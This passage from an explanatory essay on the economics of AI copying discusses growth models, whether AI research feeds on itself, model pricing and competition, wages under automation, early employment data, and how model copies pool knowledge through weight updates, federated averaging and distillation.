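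| Share of costs that AI makes free | Output multiplied by, if σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The objection is strong if σ is low and much weaker if σ is close to 1. Nobody has observed an economy in which machines do 95 per cent of the work at no cost, so economists have to infer σ from much smaller changes.

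Jones and Tonetti also use their model to explain past growth. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, but had kept improving the machines they already used, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87 per cent lower. This fits the weak-links account, because better machines helped most when they spread to new tasks. The weakest part of the evidence is the measure of automation, which Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far each was automated over the decades.

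They then project growth under two assumptions. If AI continues the historical pattern for American business, annual growth rises only to 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would be without acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030, approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The second projection starts with growth of 4.2 per cent, about twice the usual rate, so it doesn't fit the present economy.

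The two futures differ because of Φ, Jones and Tonetti's measure of increasing returns. Growth can explode only if Φ is above 1. Φ is 0.95 for business as a whole and 2.06 for the computer industry. A small change in the estimates would make the cautious projection explosive too, though the explosion would still take a very long time. Weak links cause much of the delay. With Φ at 2.06, a simple equation without weak links reaches infinity in about 23 years, compared with about 40 in the full model.

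Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, get a much more dramatic result by setting σ at 1. In their model, growth explodes once AI has automated only 13 per cent of the tasks in every part of the economy, including research. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to this as automating one in ordinary production, because chip research has historically suffered less from diminishing returns. In one illustrative case, where AI automates all software research and a small fraction of everything else, growth becomes infinite within six years.

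Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of σ rules out bottlenecks, which they consider important. With bottlenecks, adding AI workers to the same tasks would bring smaller and smaller gains. They argue that growth could still explode if AI kept taking over new tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's faster projection also has AI taking over new tasks quickly, so the disagreement is largely about how soon AI will be able to do the remaining tasks. Copying makes little difference to a task until a model can do it. After that, only chips and power limit the number of AI workers who can do it, and the bottleneck could disappear much faster than if people had to train for the job.

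### Is AI research already feeding on itself?

A feedback loop would probably appear first in software research, because that research needs no new factories. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether better models could speed up the discovery of better algorithms enough for progress to keep accelerating, even with the same number of researchers and the same amount of compute.

Their test multiplies three numbers, and progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1:

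- The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. They set it at 1, since both have roughly tripled each year.
- The return to algorithms is how much capability rises as algorithms improve. They estimate it at 6.5, which means that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score.
- The return to capability is how much research effort rises with each ECI point. Nobody has measured this directly.

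With the first two at 1 and 6.5, the third has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra ECI point would therefore have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that its models made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, well below the required 15 per cent.

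Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2 to 4 per cent per point. On the other hand, the gain per point could have risen recently without being visible in an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return to capability is increasing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

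The threshold is just as uncertain. The paper lists one estimate in which algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and a gain of 9 per cent would be enough. So the conclusion that AI progress isn't yet sustaining itself depends on which estimate of past progress is right.

Any acceleration might also be narrow or brief. AI could improve quickly at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as making code run faster, without getting much better at the rest of the economy's work. Bottlenecks within AI research could also limit the acceleration. If two necessary steps in training each use half the compute, reducing one step's compute to zero only halves the total.

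In a 2026 note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation also leaves out the revenue from better models, which companies can spend on more chips. They expect this larger feedback loop to work more slowly and have not yet estimated its strength.

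## Prices, profits and wages when a skill can be copied

The owner's profit from a better model depends on how far the price of each task exceeds the cost of running the model to do it. Competition narrows that gap and can also lower the pay of people who do the same task.

### Average cost with and without running costs

Suppose a company spends F on development, its first-copy cost, and then completes N tasks for customers at a cost of m each. Its average cost per task is:

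average cost = F/N + m

Suppose two companies each spend $100 million on development. One runs an online tax calculator that costs a hundredth of a cent in computing per calculation. The other has trained an AI model that answers tax questions in writing, which costs 10 cents in chips and power per answer.

| Tasks completed | Average cost, calculator | Average cost, AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $10.00 | $10.10 |
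| 100 million | $1.00 | $1.10 |
| 1 billion | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| 10 billion | $0.01 | $0.11 |

A calculator company that handles 10 billion tasks has a tenth of the average cost of a rival that handles 1 billion, so the rival can't match its price. For the AI companies, the same difference in size means an average cost of 11 cents per task instead of 20. Running costs therefore give smaller AI companies some protection that smaller sellers of ordinary software don't have.

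The 10-cent figure applies to a company that rents chips as it needs them. A company with idle chips of its own pays only for the extra electricity, a tiny fraction of the usual price. Sellers might cut prices well below the level that pays for the hardware when there is a glut of chips, but a company whose servers are already full during a shortage has no reason to cut them.

### Competition between identical products

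*Information Rules* (1999), by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian, describes what competition does to the prices of such goods, using the example of telephone directories on CD. In 1986 the telephone company Nynex charged $10,000 for a disc covering the New York area. The executive in charge of the product left to found a rival, Pro CD, which hired typists in Beijing to copy every phone book in the United States. Its discs cost less than a dollar each to make and sold for hundreds of dollars. Other companies then compiled the same listings, and by the late 1990s a national directory cost less than $20.

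The same could happen to the AI tax adviser. Suppose two companies sell equally good answers for 15 cents. Either could charge 14 cents and win nearly all the customers, and the other would then cut its price to 13. Both have already spent their $100 million on development, so any price above the running cost of 10 cents is better than losing the sale. But at 10 cents neither recovers any of its development cost, which is the problem Romer saw in price competition.

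Shapiro and Varian concluded that a seller needs either a product that differs from its rivals' or enough volume to have the lowest average cost. One way to differ is to sell several versions of the same product. AI developers do this when they offer one model at several levels of thinking effort, or charge half price to customers who can wait for their answers. Another way is to keep the model's weights secret, which works as long as nobody else has them.

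The law can also help sellers. American copyright doesn't protect a bare list of telephone numbers, so Pro CD relied on a licence inside the box. When a buyer put the listings on the internet, an appeals court ruled in 1996 that the licence was binding, though it couldn't stop a competitor from typing in the phone books again.

### One dominant seller or many cheap ones

The largest seller spreads F over the most tasks, so it can charge less than its rivals or spend more on its next model. In *AI and the Economy*, Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) warns that economies of scale, network effects and advantages in data could produce a few dominant firms. Like Farach and colleagues, he treats the cost of serving extra users as minimal, which exaggerates the advantage of size. That advantage depends on F as well as m. If the tax adviser cost $10 billion to develop instead of $100 million, the average cost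 per task would be $1.10 for a company with 10 billion tasks and $10.10 for one with 1 billion.

The same cost structure can turn AI skills into cheap commodities if rivals catch up. In *Unit economics vs. the singularity*, the blogger thomaaaskirk points out that many users can switch to another model by changing one setting, and that a rival can train a similar model on the leader's outputs for a fraction of the original cost. Competition would then push the price down to the cost of inference, though not to zero. On this view, a developer such as Anthropic might have a profit margin closer to Walmart's 3 per cent than Microsoft's 43 per cent. Open-weight models also push prices down, even when they lag behind the best models.

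In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) present a theory in which either outcome is possible. They treat a trained model as a non-rival asset with limited capacity. Customers pay for a model's lead over the alternatives, so a rival's release can destroy most of the model's value even though the model itself hasn't changed. Zhang and Zhang call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

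Obsolescence raises average cost because the development cost is spread over fewer tasks. If the AI tax adviser completes a billion tasks a month and sells for a year, its $100 million development cost adds 0.8 cents to each task. If customers switch to a better model after three months, the development cost adds 3.3 cents to each task.

In Zhang and Zhang's theory, a popular model brings its owner more user feedback, which the owner can use to improve the model and attract more users. If companies learn from this feedback fast enough compared with the rate at which it goes out of date, a small lead grows until one firm dominates. Otherwise, several similar firms survive. Zhang and Zhang tested the theory in a simulation built from the same mechanisms, so the test can't establish which case describes the real industry.

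Companies that build products on other firms' models may lose customers when those models improve. A translation app might owe its success to carefully written instructions and a list of legal terms. If the next general model translates contracts just as well without them, customers no longer need the app.

Lower prices don't necessarily reduce the model owner's revenue. Zhang and Zhang expect customers to respond to cheaper tokens by using agents that reason for longer and keep more text in memory. If the price halves and use triples, total spending rises by half.

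There is little evidence on actual profits. thomaaaskirk cites estimates from unnamed sources that Anthropic makes a gross margin of 70 per cent on compute, and expected it to have its first profitable quarter soon. If the estimates are right, $10 of sales uses $3 of compute, and competition could cut prices by up to 70 per cent before they reached the cost of running the models. Anthropic also has to pay for training and staff out of that margin, so its profit is smaller.

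Zhu's data showed that developers have competed mostly by releasing better models, and less by cutting the prices of old ones. Sellers compete this way when their products differ. Slower progress would be a harder test of the prediction that models will become commodities, because the leading developers would then have little but price to compete on.

### Superstars who don't own their recordings

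Wages can also become more unequal when one person's skill reaches a large market. Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) gives two reasons why a few performers earn so much more than others who are nearly as good. First, quantity is a poor substitute for quality, since several mediocre concerts don't add up to one great one. Second, technology lets a performer reach a much larger audience without a matching rise in cost.

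Suppose a million people each buy one album a year, all albums cost $10, and everyone agrees that one singer is 2 per cent better than the next. She sells all million albums. Without recording, she could sing to perhaps a thousand people a night, and everyone else would have to listen to someone worse. Real markets are less extreme because tastes differ, but a small difference in talent can still produce a very large difference in income.

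Recordings let one singer reach millions of listeners. Copying a model extends this to work that people used to buy from someone with limited hours. Even the best tax adviser in a country can see only a few hundred clients a year, which leaves work for thousands of others. A model with her skill could advise everyone, if there were enough chips. A singer usually earns royalties on her recordings, but the income from the model goes to the owners of the weights and chips, and the adviser whose work it learned from may get nothing.

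Running costs also weaken the superstar effect for models. Playing the best song takes no more electricity than playing the second best, but the best model may cost ten times as much to run as an adequate one. A customer with an easy question will often choose the adequate one.

Some workers could still earn very high wages. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) studies the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as AI that can perform all the tasks humans can. In one version of its model, workers differ in how easily machines can replace them. As automation advances, an ever smaller fraction of workers earn ever higher wages, while most workers' labour loses much of its value.

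### The wage for a task that AI can do

An employer has little reason to pay a person much more than it would cost to get the same result from AI. In Esposito and Zhang's model (*AI and the Two Margins of Work*, 2026), an employer gives a task to AI when the compute plus the human time for review and correction costs less than having a person do the whole task. Esposito and Zhang both work at micro1, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models.

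Suppose the compute for an hour-long programming task costs $5, which is within Denain and colleagues' range for GPT-5, and an engineer paid $60 an hour needs six minutes to check the result. The total cost is $11, so a programmer who could do only such tasks would have to accept about $11 an hour to keep the work. The engineer can still earn $60 an hour, as long as few others can do the checking.

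An operator can run thousands of copies of the software, so the $11 limit can apply to all programmers, most of whom would never have to compete with a single machine. The limit holds only while chips are available at that price, so a chip shortage protects wages and cheaper inference lowers them.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out where this leads if compute can do all economically valuable work. Wages approach the opportunity cost of the compute needed to reproduce a person's work, meaning what that compute could have earned elsewhere. In a simple version with identical workers, output is:

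Y = A × (Q + q × H)

In Restrepo's model, each worker earns A × q, where A is the output from each unit of compute and q is the compute that can do one worker's job. If the economy's compute can do as much work as its people, labour gets half of all income. If the stock of compute then grows to 99 times its size, output rises by a factor of 50 and labour's share falls to 1 per cent, but the wage is still A × q. Restrepo can therefore conclude that labour's share of income tends towards zero without concluding that wages do.

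The earlier hardware figures imply that about four H100s would match a brain doing 10¹⁵ operations a second. At $2.50 an hour each, they would cost about $10 an hour, which is a rough estimate of such a wage. The brain figure is very uncertain, and better algorithms would reduce the compute needed for the same work, so the wage could be far from $10.

### A race between automation and capital

Wages could rise a long way before they fell. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, production combines many small tasks that can't easily replace one another. People can do all the tasks, while capital, which includes machines and compute, can do only those that someone has learned to automate. One unit of capital does as much work on an automated task as one worker.

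The table shows a case with nine units of capital per worker and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. It gives output and pay as multiples of what one worker produces without automation.

| Share of tasks automated | Output per worker | Wage | Return on a unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.04 |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 0.29 |
| 80% | 9 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| 90% or more | 10 | 1 | 1 |

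At first, machines take over some tasks and people concentrate on the rest. Their work is still essential and in short supply, so the wage more than quadruples. Once more than about 70 per cent of tasks are automated, too many people compete for the remaining ones and the wage falls. At 90 per cent, some people have to return to automated tasks, where they compete directly with capital, so a worker earns only what a unit of capital does. Output is then ten times what it was without automation, and nine tenths of it goes to the owners of capital.

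With 99 units of capital per worker instead of nine, the wage at 90 per cent automation would be about 30 instead of 1. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation. Copying probably favours automation, at least for a while, because once a model can do a task, its owner can offer it to employers everywhere within days, while a chip factory takes years to build.

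They simulate four versions of the race. If some tasks always remain too complex to automate and AI takes over the others steadily, wages rise forever. If AI can do every task within 20 years, or within five, wages eventually collapse. In the 20-year case, wages grow at first but collapse before automation is complete, according to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). In the fourth version, AI automates a large group of tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse, then recover once there is enough capital to make labour scarce again.

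Owners of whatever is scarce gain in the meantime. Korinek and Suh find that compute could earn very high returns until supply catches up with demand, and then the same returns as other capital. Minerals are a more lasting constraint because nobody can make more of them. In the model, they hold back growth and worsen the outlook for wages. A society could also keep labour scarce by reserving jobs such as judge and priest for people. If there were enough of these "nostalgic jobs", wages could keep growing even after AI could do everything.

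A common objection is that new technology has always created new kinds of work. Esposito and Zhang cite an estimate that about 60 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940. Korinek and Suh answer that new jobs combine old tasks in new ways. Prompt engineering, for example, means deciding what output is wanted, writing an instruction, and reading and judging the result. If AI can already do each of these tasks, it can do the new job from the first day. We can't tell from history whether AI will create new work for people, because no earlier machine could do most of the small tasks that make up a typical new job.

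### Employment since ChatGPT

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for early effects in records from the American payroll company ADP. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that remain in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with or do.

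They found no sign of mass job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6 per cent in the whole sample and about 4 per cent in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). There was no comparable gap for experienced workers.

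Employers mainly hired fewer young people, with no extra rise in departures. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do a task for them, with no similar pattern where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

The size of the effect depends on what else the comparison accounts for. The next table shows how much further employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in the most exposed group than in the least exposed, in a sample of firms that goes back to 2018.

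| Other differences between occupations taken into account | Gap in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

With all three, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −19 to +3, so it now includes zero. Most of this change comes from allowing for education, which is hard to interpret. Something other than AI may have reduced demand for young graduates, or AI may have done so because graduates do the work it is good at. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which counts somewhat against the first explanation. They present their results as early indicators and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

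Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no such warning in the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official American unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who were no longer in education. They compared summers with earlier summers because unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year.

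TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026) puts the unemployment rate for recent college graduates at 7.3 per cent in summer 2026, compared with 6.3 per cent in 2022 and 7.8 per cent in 2024. The rate hadn't risen significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. Including them raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

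The two studies conflict less than they appear to. A graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a shop instead doesn't count towards employment in an exposed occupation, but isn't unemployed either. Even in the ADP sample, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9 per cent, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the losses. An effect of that size would be hard to see in a survey where the rate moved by 1.5 points between 2022 and 2024 anyway. Fairlie and Wu's results do count against the stronger claim that AI has already kept large numbers of graduates out of work.

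Other government data support the finding on hiring. *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, uses records that match employers to employees. Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the industry and state combinations most exposed to AI fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them.

The timing suggests that AI may not be the only cause. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out, and he suspects remote work. The New York Fed found that companies are less willing to hire new graduates into jobs that can be done remotely. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence of a link between remote work and unemployment in 2026. But remote work accounts for only a small part of the gap in the ADP data,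 which kept widening until mid-2026. Remote work may well have started the decline, but it doesn't easily explain why young workers fared worst where people use AI to do whole tasks.

Esposito and Zhang found no relationship between exposure to language models and jobs gained or lost at individual workplaces up to early 2026. They acknowledge that they would see the same result if AI had no effect or if firms were adopting it slowly. In their model, a sudden improvement in AI immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6 per cent. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours dip by only about a quarter of a per cent, because existing firms have time to expand and new ones to start hiring.

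So far, the theory's prediction about wages has less support than its prediction about jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employers have adjusted headcount rather than base pay. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, find that AI's positive effect on wage growth has weakened markedly since language models arrived, and that the chances of finding a job have fallen more for workers with high exposure to AI. Employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, so it would not be surprising if hiring fell before pay.

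Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge from textbooks and written procedures more easily than the tacit knowledge people gain by practice. Experienced workers would then have the scarce skills that complement AI, which would explain why their employment has held up. But they gained their experience in junior jobs. An employer that stops hiring juniors can save money now and recruit experienced people from other firms later, but only if those firms have kept hiring juniors.

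## How copies pool and pass on what they learn

Experienced staff usually have to teach each new colleague the job. A company that runs many copies of one model can pass on skills more quickly by sending every machine a new file of weights, averaging the changes that different copies have made to their weights, or training one model to imitate another.

### Sending out a new file

A developer that improves its translation model can upgrade every machine running it by copying a file, whereas an airline that changes a cockpit procedure has to retrain every pilot. Suppose the file is 400 gigabytes and the developer wants to upgrade 10,000 machines, each with a connection of 10 gigabits a second. Sending the file to one machine takes a little over five minutes. If every machine that has the file then passes it on to one that doesn't, the number of machines with it doubles each round, and all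 10,000 have it after 14 rounds, or about 75 minutes.

An upgrade overwrites a copy's old weights with new ones. If a hospital has trained its copy further on its own forms and abbreviations, the upgrade deletes what that copy learned, and the hospital has to repeat the training on the new model. Replacing the weights spreads what the developer's central model has learned, but it doesn't collect anything from the copies already in use.

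### Averaging the weights

A phone keyboard that suggests the next word would improve if it could learn from everyone's messages, but people type passwords and private matters into their phones. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed a method, federated averaging, that leaves the messages where they are. In each round a server sends the current weights to a random selection of phones. Each phone trains its copy on its own messages and returns the result, and the server combines the copies into one new model:

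w = (n₁/n) × w₁ + (n₂/n) × w₂ + … + (n_K/n) × w_K

Here w₁ is the value of one weight after training on the first phone, n₁ is the number of training examples on that phone, K is the number of phones and n is the total number of examples. The server does the same sum for every weight in the model. Phones with more examples have more influence on the result.

Two copies can pool what they learn by averaging their weights, with each copy counted in proportion to the number of examples it trained on. If copy A trains on 300 examples and copy B on 100, A counts for three quarters of the average.

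| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Shared starting point | 0.40 | −1.00 |
| Copy A after training | 0.60 | −0.90 |
| Copy B after training | 0.20 | −1.30 |
| Average | 0.50 | −1.00 |

The first weight moves halfway towards A's value. The second ends where it began, because A's increase and B's decrease cancel out. This is good if the two copies disagreed only because of quirks in their examples, but bad if each had learned something true about its own users, such as whether they use British or American spelling.

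Copies of a model in large data centres pool what they learn in much the same way throughout training. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes an image-recognition model that Google had trained for about six months. Many replicas worked on different batches of images, and each sent its proposed weight changes to a shared server, which sent back new weights. In his later talk on digital intelligence, Hinton says this kind of sharing is why chatbots like GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

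Phones can't exchange weights so often, because their connections are slow and they are frequently offline. McMahan and colleagues therefore let each copy take many training steps between exchanges, which cut the number of rounds of exchange by a factor of 10 to 100. The method still suits small models best. McMahan and colleagues assumed that a phone could upload at most a megabyte a second, so a 400-gigabyte file would take more than four and a half days to upload each round. One of their test networks had 199,210 weights, or about 0.8 megabytes at four bytes each.

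Keeping messages on the phone doesn't guarantee privacy. In a very simple model with a separate weight for each word, whoever runs the server can tell which words someone typed by looking at which weights changed.

### When averaging destroys a skill

Averaging needs a matching weight in each model, so the models must have the same architecture (the same arrangement of layers and connections). Usually they must also start training from the same weights.

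A network with two units shows why. Each unit multiplies the input by its weight and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the network adds the two outputs. With weights of 1 and −1, an input of 5 gives 5 + 0 = 5, and an input of −5 gives 0 + 5 = 5, so the network has learned to remove minus signs. A second network with weights of −1 and 1 does the same thing with its units in the opposite order. Averaging the two networks' weights gives 0 and 0, which makes a network that outputs 0 for every input.

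Two large networks trained from different random starting weights can have similar skills in different places. McMahan and colleagues tested this on networks that recognise handwritten digits. They trained two networks on separate sets of 600 images and averaged their weights. When the networks had started from different random weights, the average performed much worse than either. When they had started from the same weights, the average performed better than either on the full set of 60,000 images.

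Copies that start from the same weights are more likely to merge successfully, but merging can still fail if they train for a long time on very different data. Hinton's claim about easy sharing was also limited to agents with identical weights, according to TMTPost's report of his 2025 speech in Shanghai. A company can therefore merge the work of its own copies much more easily than it can merge its model with a competitor's.

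### Learning from a teacher's doubts

Distillation avoids the problem of matching weights because it uses only the models' outputs. An engineer runs a trained model, the teacher, on a set of examples, then trains a second model, the student, to give the same outputs. The student can be smaller or have a completely different design.

The teacher's full output contains more than its final answer. Asked to label a photograph of a BMW, it gives a score to every label it knows and converts the scores into probabilities:

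probability of label i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score for label i, and T is the temperature, the same setting that controls how randomly a language model picks tokens. Suppose the scores are 10 for a BMW, 4 for a garbage truck and −2 for a carrot.

| Label | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| BMW | 99.75% | 71.8% |
| Garbage truck | 0.25% | 21.6% |
| Carrot | 0.0006% | 6.5% |

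The student learns from the teacher's probabilities that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than a carrot, which it couldn't learn from the label "BMW" alone. Knowing this helps it with pictures it hasn't seen. At the normal temperature of 1, the smaller probabilities are so close to zero that they hardly affect training, so the engineer raises the temperature for both models and returns the student's to 1 afterward.

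Hinton and colleagues used handwritten digits to measure the benefit of distillation, which trains a small network on a larger one's outputs. The large network made 67 errors on the test images. The smaller one made 146 when trained on the correct labels alone and 74 when also trained on the probabilities the large network assigned to each digit. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because the network that made 146 errors was trained without any of the usual protections against memorising its training images.

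They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. At first the student got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test wrong, mainly because it had learned that the answer was almost never 3. After the researchers raised its overall tendency to answer 3, it got only 14 wrong. It had apparently learned the shape from the teacher's outputs, which indicated which 2s and 8s looked a little like 3s. The researchers used the test results to choose the size of the adjustment, so a student in ordinary use might do less well.

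Their speech-recognition experiment is stronger evidence that training on the probabilities reduces the amount of data needed. A model trained on the full collection of about 2,000 hours of speech correctly identified 58.9 per cent of short stretches of sound. With 3 per cent of the data, the same design reached 44.5 per cent when trained on the correct answers and 57.0 per cent when trained on the probabilities from another model, which still had to be trained on the full collection first.

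Distillation can also pool the skills of models whose weights can't usefully be averaged. Averaging the predictions of ten speech models trained from different random starts gave 61.1 per cent accuracy, and a single student model trained on those averages reached 60.8 per cent. The swapped units in the earlier example do no harm here, because both networks give the same answers, and averaging those answers leaves them unchanged.

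Distillation works less well when the teacher almost always gives nearly all the probability to one answer. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) notes that the teacher's probabilities then look much like plain labels, which defeats the purpose of using them. A higher temperature can magnify the small differences between probabilities, but some of those differences may be noise. A student that is much too small can't reproduce everything the teacher does, and a student of any size learns only the teacher behavior that the training examples elicit. A company that sells access to a model usually reveals the text it generates but few or none of the probabilities. A competitor can still train a student on that text without permission.

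### A hundred bits against a trillion

Hinton counts bits to compare how people teach each other with how copies of an AI share what they learn. A sentence conveys roughly 100 bits, according to the account of his argument in the blog Jason vs the Noise (2026). He says in a podcast interview, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, that copies with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" when they average their updates. At 100 bits per sentence, that equals about ten billion sentences.

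Both figures are reasonable as measures of traffic. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit per letter, so a 20-word sentence contains about 100 bits. One bit per connection is modest, since sending every weight at two bytes each would take 16 trillion bits. *Living Together*, a 2017 paper comparing human and machine intelligence, cites an estimate that people can talk or read at up to 60 bits a second. At that speed, a trillion bits would take about 530 years, compared with 17 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second link.

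But most of those bits may carry no new knowledge. Suppose one copy has learned a customer's new ten-digit phone number, which is about 33 bits. To share it by averaging, the copy has to send changes to a trillion weights, even though a colleague could pass on the number in a sentence.

If 1,000 copies contribute equally and only one has learned the number, averaging divides that copy's weight changes by 1,000, which may make them too small for the combined model to recall it. Averaging works better for lessons that many copies have learned independently, such as a common turn of phrase, than for a fact that only one has learned. Adding the changes together instead would keep the fact, but the thousand sets of changes might interfere with one another.

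An update also can't hold more information than the data the copy trained on, as McMahan and colleagues point out. A copy that has read one 1,000-word report has taken in perhaps 5,000 or 6,000 bits of new text, however large the file it sends afterwards.

Estimates for people show the same gap between capacity and content. *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (2021) contrasts an estimate of the human brain's capacity, about 10¹⁴ bits based on counting synapses, with a 1986 estimate that human memory usefully holds about 10⁹ bits. If every bit of Hinton's exchange were useful knowledge, each exchange would transfer as much as a thousand people's memories usefully hold.

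The connection between copies in a data centre rarely limits them. Ten thousand copies can read different documents and combine what they learn within minutes, whereas 10,000 people would need years to explain their reading to one another. How much the copies gain depends on what they read and how well the training works.

### Why chatbots don't learn from every conversation

MIT Sloan quotes Hinton as putting the claim more simply: "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." Someone who corrects a chatbot might reasonably conclude that it will now give everyone the right answer.

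AI copies generally won't learn and share instantly. In OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), a physicist objects that today's chatbots do nearly all their learning before release. When a chatbot seems to remember a user, its software has saved notes from earlier conversations and added them to the new one, without changing the model's weights. The physicist also doubts that a provider could easily turn millions of conversations into useful weight changes, and points out that training on one server's data might raise a weight that training on another's would lower.

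The last objection is the weakest, because averaging can always resolve such conflicts and does so constantly during training in data centres. The other objections accurately describe current services. Hinton's claim fits what happens during training, and between one version of a model and the next, much better than what happens during a chat.

Copies can easily pool some knowledge through saved notes. If a hospital adds an abbreviation to a document that every copy reads before starting work, all the copies can use it at once. But they have to reread the document in every conversation, so a 1,000-token note used in a million conversations adds a billion tokens of input. A page of notes is also a poor way to teach a skill that takes practice.

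Developers could update the weights more often, but new training can erase old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a model multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results. It has learned weights of 1 and 1, so inputs of 1 and 1 correctly give 2. It then trains on a new example where inputs of 1 and 0 should give 3. Because the second input is zero, training changes only the first weight, which rises to 3. The model now gets the new example right, but inputs of 1 and 1 give 4 instead of 2.

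If the model had been trained on the old example alongside the new one, it would have reached weights of 3 and −1, which fit both. Engineers use this method on real models. When Hinton and colleagues turned copies of a general image model into specialists, they drew half of each specialist's training examples from its own subject and half from everything else. Repeating old examples protects old skills but adds computation to every update, and a company that no longer has the original training data can't do it fully.

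A provider that trained its model on live conversations would also have to check them, since users make mistakes and some would teach the model falsehoods on purpose. Any errors the checks missed would spread to every copy.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on learning by trial and error, considers continual learning on the job central to the next stage of AI. China Daily's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025) reports his view that most machine learning today transfers knowledge people already have.

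### Patel's company of copies

In an essay on automated firms, Dwarkesh Patel describes what a company might do if all these methods worked well. He gives the essay 25 per cent odds of being roughly right. He imagines an AI version of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, whose copies replace the company's 30,000 middle managers, review every piece of code and answer every customer. A central "mega-Sundar" sends out smaller, specialised copies, then absorbs what they have learned. The company could also copy a whole team that had worked well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects.

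He expects merging to go beyond averaging. The central model might read summaries that the copies write, exchange internal representations with them directly, or edit particular insights into its weights. Successful AI companies could then reproduce, which human companies can't do because their culture and know-how are spread among people who leave.

Copying is the best-supported step in this process, and reabsorbing what the copies learn is the most doubtful. By 2015, Hinton and colleagues had trained 61 specialists from one general image model, each for a group of labels that the general model tended to confuse. Together the specialists raised its accuracy from 25.0 to 26.1 per cent, and each took days to train instead of weeks. But the researchers hadn't shown that they could distil the specialists' knowledge back into the single large model. Techniques have improved since, but Patel's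 "perfect knowledge transfer" would need a central model that could absorb the knowledge of millions of specialists without losing what made each useful.

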